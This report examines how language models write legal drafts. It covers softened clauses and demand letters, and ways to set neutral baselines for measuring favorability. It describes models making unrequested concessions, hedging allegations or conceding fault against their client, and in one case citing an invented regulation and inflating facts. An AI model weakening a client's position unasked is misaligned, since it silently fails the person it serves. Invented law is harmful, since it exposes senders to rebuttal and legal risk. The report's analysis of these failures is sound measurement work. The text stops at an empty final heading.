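# Softening in legal drafts written by language models: what has been observed and how to measure it

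## What it means for a model to soften a legal draft

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can write contract clauses and demand letters (letters that set out a claim and ask for payment or action before a lawsuit) from a one-line request. Some users who ask for a document that favors their side report getting a milder one. In this report, softening means writing a draft that favors the client less than the instruction asked for, when the user did not request the change. The client is whoever asked for the draft, whether or not they have a lawyer.

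The definition assumes that a draft should favor one side. A signed contract may come close to being a neutral record of what two parties agreed, but a first draft usually doesn't.

### Why a first draft takes a side

Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Preamble* to the state's conduct rules for lawyers, a lawyer who negotiates seeks a result advantageous to the client, within the limits of honest dealing. The other party protects its own interests, often through a lawyer who answers the draft with a redline (a marked-up set of proposed changes). Drafters know this, so they ask for more in the first draft than they expect to keep. According to Badawi and de Fontenay's *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* (2019), part of the job is deciding how strongly to tilt the draft toward the client.

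Vendors and customers can start far apart on liability in software and IT contracts. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability?* (2022) compared 880 standard forms written by vendors, 117 written by customers and 289 negotiated contracts, all for low-risk deals under US law. Almost 97% of the vendor forms capped the vendor's liability, while almost 53% of the customer forms had no cap.

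The opening position's effect on the final deal is less clear than lawyers tend to believe. Badawi and de Fontenay studied 867 agreements to buy US public companies, signed between 2007 and 2016. Drafting first made little or no difference to breakup fees, which are plain sums of money that clients watch closely. It was associated with better results on complex terms that lawyers negotiate among themselves, such as the clause that defines when a buyer may walk away because the target's business has deteriorated. These are correlations from very large mergers, so they apply to a software subscription only by analogy. But most of the clauses discussed below are, like those complex terms, wordy and hard to price.

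A client-favorable draft is written to allocate rights, money and risk to the advantage of the party who ordered it, but it can ask for less than the maximum without being soft. In *How to Improve Your Company's Form Software License Agreement*, part of a series for software vendors, the law firm Koley Jessen advises vendors to include one protection for the customer in their standard form, because customers expect it, and then to narrow it.

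### The terms that move risk

An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay certain losses of the other, much as an insurer does. In technology contracts, those losses normally come from an outsider's lawsuit (Horgan, 2024, *What is Indemnification Anyway?*). Suppose a retailer subscribes to inventory software and a patent holder sues the retailer for using it. If the vendor has indemnified the retailer against such claims, the vendor pays. The usual wording is "defend, indemnify and hold harmless", where "defend" adds a separate duty to pay the lawyers from the moment the claim arrives, even if the claim is baseless. Those legal fees can cost the indemnifying party hundreds of thousands of dollars even if the defense succeeds.

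A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other under the contract, often a multiple of the fees. A companion clause usually rules out indirect losses such as lost profits. Carve-outs are the kinds of claim to which the cap does not apply, so every carve-out from a vendor's cap helps the customer. More than 75% of the negotiated agreements in Legal Evolution's data had carve-outs from the vendor's cap, most commonly for indemnities, breaches of confidentiality, death or injury, and fraud or willful misconduct.

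A warranty is a promise about the product, for instance that the software will work as its manual describes. A warranty disclaimer removes promises that the vendor has not expressly made. In the warranty part of its series, Koley Jessen recommends that vendors give one narrow warranty for a fixed period, disclaim the rest, and list the only remedies the customer gets if the vendor breaches the warranty.

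Termination rights determine who can leave the contract, when, and at what cost. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of contract clauses for testing search systems, includes a clause that lets Bank of America leave for convenience, without further charge, on 45 days' notice to its supplier. Another clause lets either party leave on two weeks' notice. According to Classen (2021) in *SaaS Agreements*, a guide to contracts for software used over the internet, cloud vendors also want the power to suspend a customer's access at once for misuse, while customers ask for notice and time to fix the problem.

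### One indemnity in two versions

Suppose a software vendor asks a model for a short indemnity clause that favors the vendor. The two clauses below are invented for illustration, loosely following Classen's model wording. The first does what the vendor asked:

> Customer will defend, indemnify and hold harmless Vendor from all third-party claims, and all resulting losses and legal fees, arising from (a) Customer's breach of this Agreement, (b) any data or content that Customer supplies, or (c) the negligence of Customer or its staff.

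The second is a mutual clause, one that binds or protects both parties in the same terms. Bold type marks the changes:

> **Each party** will defend, indemnify and hold harmless **the other party** from all third-party claims, and all resulting losses and legal fees, arising from (a) **the indemnifying party's** breach of this Agreement, (b) any data, content **or software** that **the indemnifying party** supplies, or (c) the **gross** negligence of **the indemnifying party** or its staff.

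| Change | Risk that moves back to the vendor |
|---|---|
| "Each party" replaces "Customer" | The vendor owed nothing under the first version. Now it has to defend the customer and pay the customer's losses. |
| "The indemnifying party's breach" replaces "Customer's breach" | If the vendor skips a promised security measure and people sue the customer over leaked data, the vendor pays. |
| "Or software" joins the list in (b) | The vendor pays when an outsider claims that the vendor's software infringes a patent or copyright. |
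| "Gross negligence" replaces "negligence" | If the customer's staff are merely careless and someone sues the vendor over it, item (c) no longer makes the customer pay. The vendor also takes on claims from its own gross negligence. |

Each row is an unrequested concession, meaning a single term that helps the other side and that the instruction did not call for. Some of these concessions hurt the vendor more than others. Horgan regards the infringement indemnity as something customers can expect, and refusing it would be an aggressive position for a vendor. This vendor would probably have agreed to it in negotiation, but with exceptions that the mutual version lacks, such as one for software that the customer had modified. The indemnity for breach of contract is harder to justify. Koley Jessen tells vendors to leave it out of their forms because many customers never ask for it.

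### The forms softening takes

The simplest form of softening is a changed term. For example, a vendor asks for a liability cap of three months' fees, and the model writes twelve. Anyone who compares the draft with the instruction can find the change.

Softening that adds protections for the other side takes more reading to detect. Wang and colleagues print a seller's liability cap, written by a language model, with carve-outs for gross negligence, willful misconduct and fraud, breach of confidentiality, and liability that no contract can exclude. If the seller had asked for the most protective cap available, the confidentiality carve-out could count as softening. The printed example includes no such instruction, so it illustrates this form of softening but can't be counted as a case of it. The lawyers who annotated the cap objected to other features, such as an opening phrase that contradicted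 the carve-outs. Their only comment on the separate list of exceptions was about its placement.

When a draft omits a protection, the reader has no wording to object to. A customer's draft might promise that the vendor will "indemnify" but not "defend". In most US states the vendor then has no duty to defend, as ACC Docket's *Contracts Corner* points out, and the customer may have to pay the legal costs until a court reaches a final decision. A non-lawyer is unlikely to notice that "defend" is missing.

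In a demand letter, softening mostly affects tone and certainty. Terms.Law's *Why Your Claude AI Demand Letter Sounds Professional But Gets Ignored* (2025), by a California attorney, gives several examples from letters written with Claude. An allegation of breach becomes a statement that services "may not have fully aligned" with the specifications. Sympathy for the other side's "operational challenges" reads like an admission of shared fault. The letter proposes a call to look for common ground when it needed a sum, a date and a threat of arbitration. This is one practitioner's description of a pattern, with no count of how often it occurs. If the client doesn't know whether the other side broke the contract, "may have" is accurate. Terms.Law advises stating only what the client can prove.

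### What looks like softening but is something else

A user who types "write a termination clause" and names no side hasn't asked for a position that the model could weaken. Wang and colleagues illustrate a search for "termination for convenience" with five clauses. Three are mutual and two let only the customer terminate, but all five answer the request. So a mutual draft in reply to such a prompt isn't softened, though it may show what the model does by default.

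An open refusal or a warning also differs from softening, because the user can see it. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reported on a comparison of 13 AI tools with in-house lawyers. In the high-risk scenarios, tools built for legal work attached explicit risk warnings to 83% of their drafts and general-purpose tools to 55%; the lawyers attached none. One warning concerned a penalty clause that might be unenforceable in New York. A model that writes the clause as ordered and adds such a warning has not softened the draft. A draft that weakens the clause and explains the change in a note still counts as softened, but the client can quickly reverse the change, so anyone counting softened drafts should record whether the model disclosed it.

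The law requires some changes. Classen cites *Clark Street Wine and Spirits v. Emporos Systems*, a 2010 federal case from New York, as an instance of a court voiding a liability limit where the provider had been reckless or grossly negligent with a customer's data. Where that is the law, a carve-out for gross negligence removes a protection the vendor never really had. That rule does not justify a carve-out for ordinary breaches of confidentiality. A reviewer has to check each term against the governing law, even when a change is described as "legally necessary" in the model's output.

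### Softer than what?

Whether a draft is soft depends on what it is compared with. The comparison may be with the instruction, with a human lawyer's draft for the same client, or with a neutral baseline, the zero point on a scale of how much a clause favors one side or the other. A draft can be soft by one of these comparisons and not by another.

The vendor in the earlier example asked for a cap of three months' fees and got twelve, so the draft is plainly softer than the instruction. But the cap is ordinary compared with the negotiated contracts in Legal Evolution's data, where twelve months was the most common result, at 39%, and only 3.5% of contracts had a lower cap. The same cap would look very favorable to the vendor compared with the customers' own forms, since most of those had no cap and over 70% of the rest set it at all fees paid or higher.

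If the vendor had asked only for a cap that "favors us", the instruction would contain no number to compare the model's draft with, and a lawyer's draft would be the natural substitute. The lawyers in the study that LawNext covered were better than the tools at avoiding unnecessary concessions, but they also made mistakes. One wrote 9% into a clause that called for a 10% penalty, a figure every tool got right. Someone therefore has to check a lawyer's draft before using it as a reference.

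### Mutual, market-standard and fair

People often treat these three words as near synonyms for "balanced", and much confusion about softening starts there.

A mutual clause uses the same wording for both parties, but it can burden one much more than the other when their obligations differ. Buchanan's *Indemnification in commercial agreements* gives the standard example of one party that sells products and another that only has to pay for them. A broad mutual indemnity for breach of contract strongly favors the buyer, because the seller can break the contract in dozens of ways and the buyer in essentially one. For the same reason, item (a) in the mutual clause above exposes the vendor to more liability than the other party.

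A market-standard clause is the kind most often agreed in comparable deals, and it may or may not be balanced. The vendor's liability cap is standard but unbalanced. Almost 93% of the negotiated agreements in Legal Evolution's data had one. For a customer paying $5,000 a month, the most common version limits recovery to $60,000. If the vendor loses the customer's data and the loss comes to $900,000, the customer bears $840,000 of it, unless a carve-out or a separate higher cap applies. Contracts cap the customer's liability less often. Mack reports in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that 81% of contracts for internet-based software cap the vendor's liability and 44% cap the customer's. Among AI vendors, the figures are 88% and 38%.

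Fairness is a judgment about whether the allocation of risk makes sense given the price, the bargaining and who could have prevented the loss, and informed people disagree about it. Classen argues that a cloud vendor is not its customer's insurer and shouldn't have to carry risks that the customer chose to outsource. Classen also notes that much of what a customer loses in a data breach may be indirect loss, which vendors almost always exclude liability for. A one-sided term can be fair. For example, only the vendor gives an infringement indemnity, but the vendor wrote or chose the code and is usually better placed to know where it came from.

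So the same market-standard sentence can be soft for one client and not for another. If a customer asks for unlimited vendor liability and the draft caps it at twelve months' fees, the customer has lost most of what it asked for. The same cap is not soft for a vendor who requested it.

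## What lawyers and users report, and how much a report can show

The most detailed complaint about softening concerns demand letters and comes from Sergei Tokmakov, the California attorney behind Terms.Law. The earlier examples of hedged wording came from his November 2025 article on Claude. Most of what other lawyers have published about AI drafts is also anecdotal, and much of it reports the opposite of softening.

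### The payment-processor letter

The founder of a software company had a dispute with a payment processor. He chose Claude to draft his letter because he had heard that it was more reliable than ChatGPT. The letter was polite, three pages long, and contained no invented law. In the fourth paragraph, Claude acknowledged that payment processing can involve "operational challenges on both sides" and expressed understanding for the processor's difficulties.

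In a two-sentence reply, the processor's legal team noted the founder's acknowledgment that "misunderstandings may have occurred on both sides" and said it considered the matter resolved because any miscommunication was mutual. The founder was baffled, and told Tokmakov that he had never said the fault was mutual and had "just tried to sound reasonable."

The sentence Tokmakov reproduces from the letter does not contain the words the processor's lawyers quoted. Similar wording appears later in the article, in a list of phrases that Claude commonly writes. The letter may have contained both sentences, the lawyers may have misquoted it, or Tokmakov may have reconstructed the exchange from memory. The difference matters because "operational challenges" is vague sympathy, while "misunderstandings on both sides" comes close to admitting that the founder helped cause the dispute.

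The reply didn't end the claim either, because a company can't end a claim by announcing that it considers the matter closed. Tokmakov advises people in this position to write again, make clear that they concede nothing, and repeat the demand. The article doesn't report how the founder's dispute ended, so we don't know what harm, if any, the sentence did.

A second case in the article is better evidence. A client wrote to a vendor that its products "appear to have quality issues" that "arguably" fell below industry standards. The vendor's lawyer answered that the client had itself called the issues arguable, and closed the matter. The client had photographs, inspection reports and written quality specifications, and could safely have made the allegation without hedging. It is less clear how much of this evidence Claude was given. If the client never mentioned the inspection reports, "appear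 to" fairly reflected the information Claude had.

Tokmakov lists six problems with Claude's letters. Hedging, sympathy and offers of talks count as softening if the user wanted a firm letter. Vague references to the law and long narratives are harder to classify. Claude tends to write "under applicable consumer protection laws" without naming one, which leaves the demand intact but easy to dismiss. In Tokmakov's typical example of a long narrative, the demand doesn't appear until the seventh of eight paragraphs. The sixth problem is that the user sees a careful letter with no fake citations and sends it without reviewing it.

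In the article, Tokmakov accepts a milder letter when the business relationship matters more than the dispute, or when a complicated dispute needs an initial explanation. He objects to getting that tone by default, and says even a friendly letter needs a clear demand and a date.

### Letters that overreach

Eight days earlier, the same attorney had published the opposite complaint about a different product. Terms.Law's *Before You Send That ChatGPT Demand Letter* (2025) begins with a tech founder who wanted the payment processor Stripe to release $47,000 in frozen funds. His ChatGPT letter cited a "Federal Banking Regulation 482.3(b)", which does not exist, and falsely claimed that federal law required a 72-hour deadline. It also threatened treble damages (three times the loss), which are not available in that kind of dispute. Stripe's legal team replied that the statute did not exist and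 closed the matter.

Other letters put the sender at risk. One threatened criminal fraud charges over a civil contract dispute, and the recipient's lawyer threatened to countersue for abuse of process. Another, in a $5,000 dispute, promised to post about the recipient's "fraudulent practices" on every social media platform unless it paid within 48 hours. According to Tokmakov, ChatGPT also inflates facts and may turn a single contact with customer service into "numerous attempts" over several weeks.

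Tokmakov writes that many of these letters also lack a specific demand, a realistic deadline or any statement of what happens next. The Claude article treats much the same omissions as weakness. A letter can therefore threaten too much and still ask for too little, and anyone who scored only its tone would miss what it fails to ask for.

In the Claude article, Terms.Law also ranks the products by how cautious or aggressive their letters are, with Claude the most cautious, followed by Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The ranking is based on Tokmakov's reading of clients' letters, and the article gives no counts. Sparks Law, another firm, opens *Why You Shouldn’t “Hire” AI to Draft your Cease & Desist Letter* by saying that GPT and Claude drafts often make the client's case worse, without distinguishing between the two. A letter can do that by conceding or threatening too much.

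### Complaints about contracts

Lawyers who write about AI-drafted contracts complain mostly about length, poor fit and contradictions. In Harris Sliwoski's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us the 48-Page Contract*, a lawyer who works on international deals estimates having read well over a hundred contracts in a year that someone had drafted or heavily revised with AI. Clients rarely volunteer that they used AI, so the lawyer usually infers it from the drafting. Many of the contracts contradict themselves so badly that the lawyer can't tell what they mean, a problem that used to come up about once a year. Users make the problem worse by asking for a safer contract, because each request adds provisions.

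In one case, a lawyer's client, an American company, confirmed that AI had written the contract it was about to send to a Chinese factory that would help develop a lighting product. The draft effectively required the company's approval for the factory's mold makers and component suppliers. It also barred the factory from ever challenging the company's intellectual property, anywhere in the world. The lawyer thought any sensible factory would fight these terms. Yet the contract was "difficult to sign without becoming useful to enforce." Nobody had confirmed the factory's legal name in Chinese, the governing law and forum were still open, and the remedies assumed American-style court orders.

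That contract would score as strongly favorable to the buyer on its wording alone, though it gave the buyer little real protection. This was overreach. The weakness came from errors about Chinese law and enforcement, and nothing in the lawyer's account suggests that the model had moved toward the factory's position.

Mondaq's *Your AI-Drafted China Contract Says It Needs A Lawyer. Listen To It* describes a case in which the model went along with the user. At least three companies had brought its author AI-drafted contracts with the same unfinished clause, which left qualified counsel to choose the governing law and forum. An open warning like this is not softening. But one company filled the blank with whatever seemed most favorable to itself, asked the AI whether the choice worked, and got a reassuring answer. The company ended up with a confidentiality agreement under Texas law and no practical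 leverage over the factory in mainland China that had its designs.

Several shorter complaints are about judgment. In National Law Review's *How Not to Use AI with Your Lawyer* (2026), the chair of the law firm Varnum's AI task force says a client's draft of a simple vendor agreement may include structures meant for multinational transactions but omit a concept that is standard in the client's industry. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Slop* (2026) describes agreements that look polished but lack the judgment that legal decisions require. Clients who run an already reviewed contract through a chatbot often get too many comments. In Realtid's *Kunder hittar 40 fel som inte är problem*, the Swedish lawyer Agnes Hammarstrand describes clearing a contract subject to one change, only for the client to come back with 30 or 40 points from ChatGPT.

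Two lawyers' accounts bear more directly on whose interests a draft serves. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Tempts Big Law Despite AI Accuracy, Privacy Worries* (2023) reports that a client asked the attorney Bianca Lindau to make sure a ChatGPT-drafted subscription agreement represented its interests. She found the agreement inconsistent and too vague about who could use the subscription, and rewrote it from scratch. In *It Looks Impressive, Until You Need It*, the attorney Aaron Hall describes testing ChatGPT and warns against default boilerplate where a contract should state the parties' own deal. Boilerplate would be softening if it replaced a stronger term the client had asked for, but Hall's complaint is that it doesn't fit the deal.

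None of these lawyers describes a client who asked for a one-sided clause and got a mutual one. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a lawyer who receives a finished contract with a mutual indemnity sees an ordinary clause and can't tell that the client had asked for something else. Lawyers can spot invented statutes and contradictory provisions without seeing the prompt. People who grade drafts for published tests know the instruction, and some of them comment on concessions.

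### A newspaper article that changed in the retelling

In Above the Law (2026), columnist Jill Switzer described a *Wall Street Journal* article from early 2026 as "a kind of LLM legal writing Olympics". She wrote that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's chatbot all hedged and were reluctant to give opinions, and added that clients don't pay for wishy-washy language.

Investor.bg's *AI генерираните текстове са навсякъде и се забелязват лесно*, a longer retelling in Bulgarian, describes an article by the editor Eben Shapiro about chatbot prose in general. Shapiro asked Claude to parody a college essay comparing James Joyce with Homer, and counted 47 hedges in the parody. But a parody of a student essay should contain hedges, so the count may only show that Claude did what Shapiro asked.

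Shapiro also had the three chatbots describe one another. In a passage quoted by the blogger ayjay (2026), ChatGPT calls Claude "an earnest grade student who will not take a position". This is a joke made on request and is no evidence of how Claude drafts a contract. Neither the Bulgarian retelling nor the quoted passage mentions a legal document.

### How to weigh a report

The first thing to look for in a report is the prompt, because a reader who has only the draft can't tell whether it falls short of what the user asked for. The prompt also shows whether the user named a side. Harris Sliwoski describes a client and a Central American company that used AI to draft their agreement together and later interpreted it in opposite ways. Because the AI was drafting for both parties, any flaws in that agreement don't show that it failed to protect one client's interests.

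Readers also need to know which model version a report describes and the date, because "Claude" and "ChatGPT" each refer to a series of models, and a tendency in one version may be gone in the next.

A report should also compare the draft with something. Terms.Law says users commonly observe that their Claude letter sounds weaker than a friend's ChatGPT letter. But the same model could produce letters that differ this much for two friends with different disputes and prompts. *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), a student article, is closer to a proper comparison. It had ChatGPT advise different types of client on a standard commercial lease, and ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often and less strongly to individuals than to companies or nonprofits.

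Most of the authors sell legal services, and some charge to fix AI drafts, which is a reason to expect more articles about failures than about drafts that worked. Their reports are still worth considering because people who review such drafts for a living see many of them.

Another reason satisfied users are missing from the reports is that a founder whose letter gets the money released has no need to show it to a lawyer. Some users whose drafts contained a concession are missing too, because they never noticed it and so didn't complain. The first gap makes softening look more common than it is, and the second makes it look less common. Nobody can tell from the reports alone which effect is larger.

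Finally, a reported case may not have happened as told. The Mondaq article states that its cases are composites with changed details, so they can illustrate a pattern but can't count as instances of it.

The table applies most of these questions to the three fullest cases.

| Question | Terms.Law on the Claude letter | Terms.Law on the Stripe letter | Harris Sliwoski on the lighting contract |
|---|---|---|---|
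| Is the prompt shown? | No | No | No |
| What did the user ask for? | A demand for the founder; he "tried to sound reasonable" | A demand for the founder; strength unknown | A contract for the buyer; strength unknown |
| Which model, and when? | Claude, no version, about October 2025 | ChatGPT, no version, about August 2025 | Unnamed AI tool, mid-2026 |
| What is the draft compared with? | The attorney's idea of a firm letter | The law, which has no such regulation | The lawyer's knowledge of Chinese factories and courts |
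| Does the author sell a remedy? | Yes, review of Claude drafts from $297 | Yes, review of ChatGPT drafts from $297 | Yes, China contract drafting |

The Stripe case is the most convincing when the prompt is missing, because citing a regulation that doesn't exist is a fault whatever the user typed. Readers need the prompt to judge a sympathetic sentence, since it is a fault only if the user wanted something firmer.

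### What the Claude report supports

The founder's later remark about sounding reasonable is the only evidence of what he asked Claude to write. If he asked for a reasonable tone, the sentence about challenges on both sides was a clumsy attempt to follow his instruction and doesn't count as softening. The sentence does count as softening if he asked for a firm demand and his remark described only his own attitude.

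It is also unclear how the site's articles were written. In the ChatGPT article, a comparison of AI tools includes the words "Claude (which I am, so I can speak to this)", so a model apparently wrote at least part of a page that is otherwise in the attorney's voice. The two articles also open with very similar stories, each with a tech founder, a payment processor and a curt reply that closes the matter. These signs make the exact wording of the letters and replies less reliable, and that wording is most of the evidence in a complaint about hedging. They don't show that Tokmakov invented either case, since a lawyer who handles processor disputes would see many similar ones.

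The report therefore makes it plausible that Claude wrote letters of this kind for some users in 2025. It doesn't show how often this happened or how much was due to the model's habits rather than the users' requests, and it isn't evidence about contract clauses. The list of warning phrases, such as "may constitute" and "could potentially", is its most useful part for a tester. A tester could give several models the same instruction and evidence file, then count those phrases only where the file proves the allegation.

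## Choosing a neutral baseline

Unlike a demand letter, a contract clause has no evidence file to show how firm it could have been. A favorability score measures how far a clause departs from the neutral baseline and toward which party, with positive numbers here favoring the vendor. The score can't be interpreted until someone has decided which clause scores zero.

Changing the baseline can change which side a draft appears to favor, but it doesn't change the difference between two drafts' scores. Suppose two drafts of a clause score +1 and +3 in the vendor's favor, and a tester then switches to a baseline two points closer to the vendor's position. The scores become −1 and +1. The first draft is still milder than the second by two points, but it no longer counts as favoring the vendor.

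### The rule that applies when a contract is silent

Default rules are the terms that courts apply when the parties have left a question open. For sales of goods in the United States, most come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a merchant's contract does not address quality, the law implies a warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If it does not address damages, the buyer can generally recover indirect losses that the seller had reason to foresee.

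Marotta-Wurgler (2007), in *What's in a Standard Form Contract*, used default rules of this kind as the zero point when scoring 647 software licenses from various markets. The study covered 23 common terms on seven subjects: acceptance of the license, permitted use, transfer, warranties, limits on liability, maintenance and support, and dispute resolution. A term scores zero if it matches the default, above zero if it treats the buyer better, and below zero if it treats the buyer worse. The scores combine into a net bias for each license. Because positive scores favor the buyer, comparing this index with the scores used here requires reversing the sign.

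Almost all the licenses had a net bias toward the software company that wrote them. Larger firms offered more one-sided terms, and so did younger firms after Marotta-Wurgler controlled for size. Business buyers got much the same terms as the general public.

The result for maintenance and support was the opposite. In a 2009 paper on whether anyone reads these licenses, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen explain that the law gives a buyer no support, so a license without any scores 0 on the index and one with at least 31 days of free support scores +1. The average was 0.68. About three-quarters of the companies included a free period, most often a year. The periods ranged from 60 days to two years, and all of them scored +1.

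The legal default can mislead as a baseline. Measured against it, any support counts in the buyer's favor, even if the vendor has built its cost into the price, and any liability cap counts against the buyer, even one that nearly every customer accepts. When almost every license in a market falls on the same side of zero, the sign of the score doesn't distinguish a harsh license from an ordinary one, though its size still can. As Bakos and colleagues note, not all the licenses were at the legal minimum, so some sellers asked for less than the law allowed.

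The legal default is easy to use, since a tester needs a lawyer and a statute but no sample of contracts, and it changes slowly. But the default isn't always clear. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help* (2011) describes two decades of conflicting decisions, including over whether software is a good under Article 2. This affects the baseline for quality, because Article 2 generally lets a buyer reject goods that fail to conform exactly, while the ordinary law of contract, which governs services, requires only substantial performance. A proposed uniform law for software contracts passed only in Maryland and Virginia. The dispute matters less for a liability cap, because neither body of law supplies one.

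### A baseline from consumer law

A contract can override most default rules, but not certain limits in consumer law, and those limits can also serve as a baseline. Under the European Union's Directive 93/13, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment.

Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018), in *CLAUDETTE*, turned that test into a grading scheme so that they could train software to find suspect clauses. They marked up the terms of service of 50 online platforms, among them Dropbox, Facebook and Spotify, and looked for eight kinds of clause:

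- limits on the provider's liability
- the provider's right to end the service
- its right to change the terms or the service
- its right to remove a user's content
- the choice of court
- the choice of governing law
- arbitration
- clauses that bind people merely for using the service

Each clause got a 1 for clearly fair, a 2 for potentially unfair or a 3 for clearly unfair.

A clause on liability got a 1 if it affirmed the liability that a provider can't exclude, such as for gross negligence or injury. It got a 2 if it limited liability for broad kinds of loss, such as lost data or an interrupted service, or used a blanket phrase like "to the fullest extent permissible by law". It got a 3 if it limited liability for physical injury, intentional harm or gross negligence. Of the 12,011 sentences in the collection, 1,032 contained a clause that was at least potentially unfair. The share ranged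 from 3.3% of sentences in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of the caller-identification service TrueCaller.

The middle of the three grades reflects both the severity of a clause and doubt about the law. Lippi and colleagues gave every clause on unilateral changes a 2 because the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the question. A new judgment could raise some of those grades to 3 even if the clauses stayed the same.

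The scheme also gives a grade of 1 (fair) to both a balanced clause and one that is very generous to the consumer, so it can't measure how strongly a draft written for the consumer favors them. It applies to terms that a business imposes on consumers, which makes it a poor baseline for a software contract that two companies negotiate. It is useful for consumer terms, because a grade of 3 rests on court rulings or on the directive's own list of suspect terms.

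### Published forms

Vendors and customers both publish standard forms that a tester can read for free, but these forms work better as the ends of a scale than as its middle. A vendor's form contains the terms vendors ask for before negotiation, so a draft that scores zero against it already favors the vendor by most other measures. In Legal Evolution's data, 51% of the vendor forms with a liability cap set it at twelve months' fees, while fewer than 3% of customer forms started there.

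A form written for both sides is a more natural baseline. Common Paper publishes free standard agreements for buying and selling software, which put a general cap on what either party can owe the other. In its *Cloud Service Agreement*, the parties enter the amount of that cap themselves, so the form gives a tester neutral wording but doesn't supply the amount. A sensible amount depends on the deal. For example, the form includes an optional $1,000 cap for claims that arise during a trial period.

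Standard wording can still favor one side. According to Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026), the standard clause on machine learning lets the vendor train its models on customers' data after aggregating it and removing identifying details. Customers increasingly object to this: 14% of the cloud agreements signed on the platform in 2026 prohibited training, up from fewer than 1% in 2024. A tester who scored that clause as zero would be treating it as neutral, even though many customers now strike it out.

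Like a mutual indemnity, a mutual cap can burden one party more than the other. Business in Box, a company that sells templates, publishes a *Licensee Oriented Software License Agreement Template* for customers. The template warns against accepting a mutual cap without exceptions, because a software failure can cost the customer many times the fees it pays.

### Terms agreed in comparable deals

Data on signed contracts show where negotiations end, so they can be used to check whether a draft is unusual. Legal Evolution treats its negotiated agreements as the final measure of market terms, and the vendors' and customers' forms as departures from them. About 30% of the negotiated agreements set the cap at a defined amount above the usual twelve months' fees. The article concludes that a market cap lies between twelve months' fees and a higher defined amount, with most agreements at the lower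 end. The most common cap is therefore also one of the lowest that customers regularly accept. A tester who treated the middle of that range as neutral would score a twelve-month cap as slightly vendor-favorable.

Common Paper's figures are more lopsided. In the year to June 2026, 96% of its cloud agreements capped liability at one times the fees. Only 2.5% had a cap of half the fees, which the report calls vendor-favorable. But these deals all start from Common Paper's own form, so the 96% figure partly reflects how often people leave a familiar term unchanged, and it can't independently confirm that the form is neutral.

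Market data also go out of date. The share of Common Paper's cloud agreements that leave some kinds of claim uncapped, typically fraud, gross negligence and willful misconduct, rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in one year. A draft without that exception was ordinary in 2025 and is slightly less so now. Anyone who uses a market norm should record its date, the size and type of deal, and the form the parties started from.

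A norm reflects the bargaining power that produced it. If vendors usually win a point in negotiations, their position becomes the baseline, and a model that writes it for everyone looks impartial. Software can build in the same assumption. *The LQ.AI Atlas*, the documentation for an AI tool that reviews contracts, lists a mutual cap at the previous twelve months' fees as "standard", but also flags that the cap reads very differently depending on which side the user is on.

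### Drafts written to serve as the zero

A tester can also have a baseline written for the purpose. The cheapest way is to ask the model itself for the clause without naming a side, then measure how far its drafts for vendors and customers move from that version. This costs almost nothing to repeat dozens of times. It shows whether naming a client changes the draft, but not whether the baseline is balanced. If the model writes a pro-vendor clause by default and the same clause when a vendor asks, the measured shift for the vendor is zero, even though the vendor got everything it wanted.

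Vendor forms far outnumbered customer forms in Legal Evolution's collection. A model that learned from a similar mix would probably favor the vendor by default when drafting a software contract. Leaving out the client's name may not make a request neutral, because "our standard subscription terms" already sounds like a vendor's wording. The baseline will also shift whenever the developer updates the model, which makes scores from two versions hard to compare.

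Even-handed drafts from a panel of lawyers come closest to measuring balance, but they are the most expensive option, and lawyers tend to find their own usual terms reasonable. A tester can limit this bias by recruiting equal numbers of lawyers who act for vendors and for customers, having them draft separately, and recording the spread of their answers as well as the midpoint. If half the panel would cap liability at twelve months' fees and half at thirty-six, the neutral baseline is the range between those caps, and a draft within that range shouldn't count as favoring either side.

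Asking a panel of lawyers what is typical may produce a different baseline from asking them what is fair, because a lawyer can know that a term is typical and still think it unfair. An earlier edition of Common Paper's *Contract Benchmark Report* combined contract data with the experience of more than 45 attorneys from large companies, startups and law firms, who helped describe what is typical. A lawyer's draft for the same client shows how far a good advocate would go, so it belongs with the design of a controlled test.

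### One liability cap, several zeros

Take this invented clause from a vendor's draft:

> Vendor's total liability under this Agreement will not exceed the fees that Customer paid in the twelve months before the claim arose.

As in the earlier example, the customer pays $5,000 a month and the vendor's breach costs the customer $900,000. We assume the customer could recover the whole loss if the contract had no cap. The table shows how much better off the vendor is under the model's draft than under each baseline, and gives the same comparison for two other drafts the model might have written.

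| Draft | Vendor pays | Against the legal default (no cap) | Against a market norm of twelve months' fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of three months' fees | $15,000 | +$885,000 | +$45,000 |
| Cap of twelve months' fees | $60,000 | +$840,000 | $0 |
| No cap | $900,000 | $0 | −$840,000 |

The twelve-month cap is strongly vendor-favorable compared with the legal default, because it leaves the customer with more than 93% of the loss. It is also correct to score the cap as neutral if the baseline is the market norm.

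A neutral form with twelve months' fees written into the blank caps the vendor's liability at the same amount as the market norm. But that form would also cap the customer's liability, and this clause doesn't, so the draft favors the vendor on that point. The omission is less unusual when compared with actual contracts for internet-based software, since fewer than half of them cap the customer's liability in Mack's figures. A tester should therefore score the amount of a cap separately from whom it protects.

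In a platform's terms for European consumers, the same sentence would score at least a 2 under Lippi and colleagues' scheme. It would probably score a 3, because it makes no exception for injury or gross negligence.

Many scoring schemes record only the direction of a term, as +1 if it is better for the vendor than the baseline, 0 if it is the same and −1 if it is worse. The choice of baseline can then hide softening completely. For the vendor who asked for a cap of three months' fees and got twelve, both caps score +1 against the legal default, so the scores don't show the change, but the score drops from +1 to 0 when the baseline is the market norm.

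The same coarse scale can also make an unbiased model look biased. If a customer asks for the strongest possible position on this term, the model writes a draft with no cap. That draft scores 0 against the legal default because the law would have given the customer the same thing anyway. The vendor's best draft scores +1. A tester who averaged the two scores would conclude that the model favors vendors, even though it did what each side asked.

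### Matching the baseline to the question

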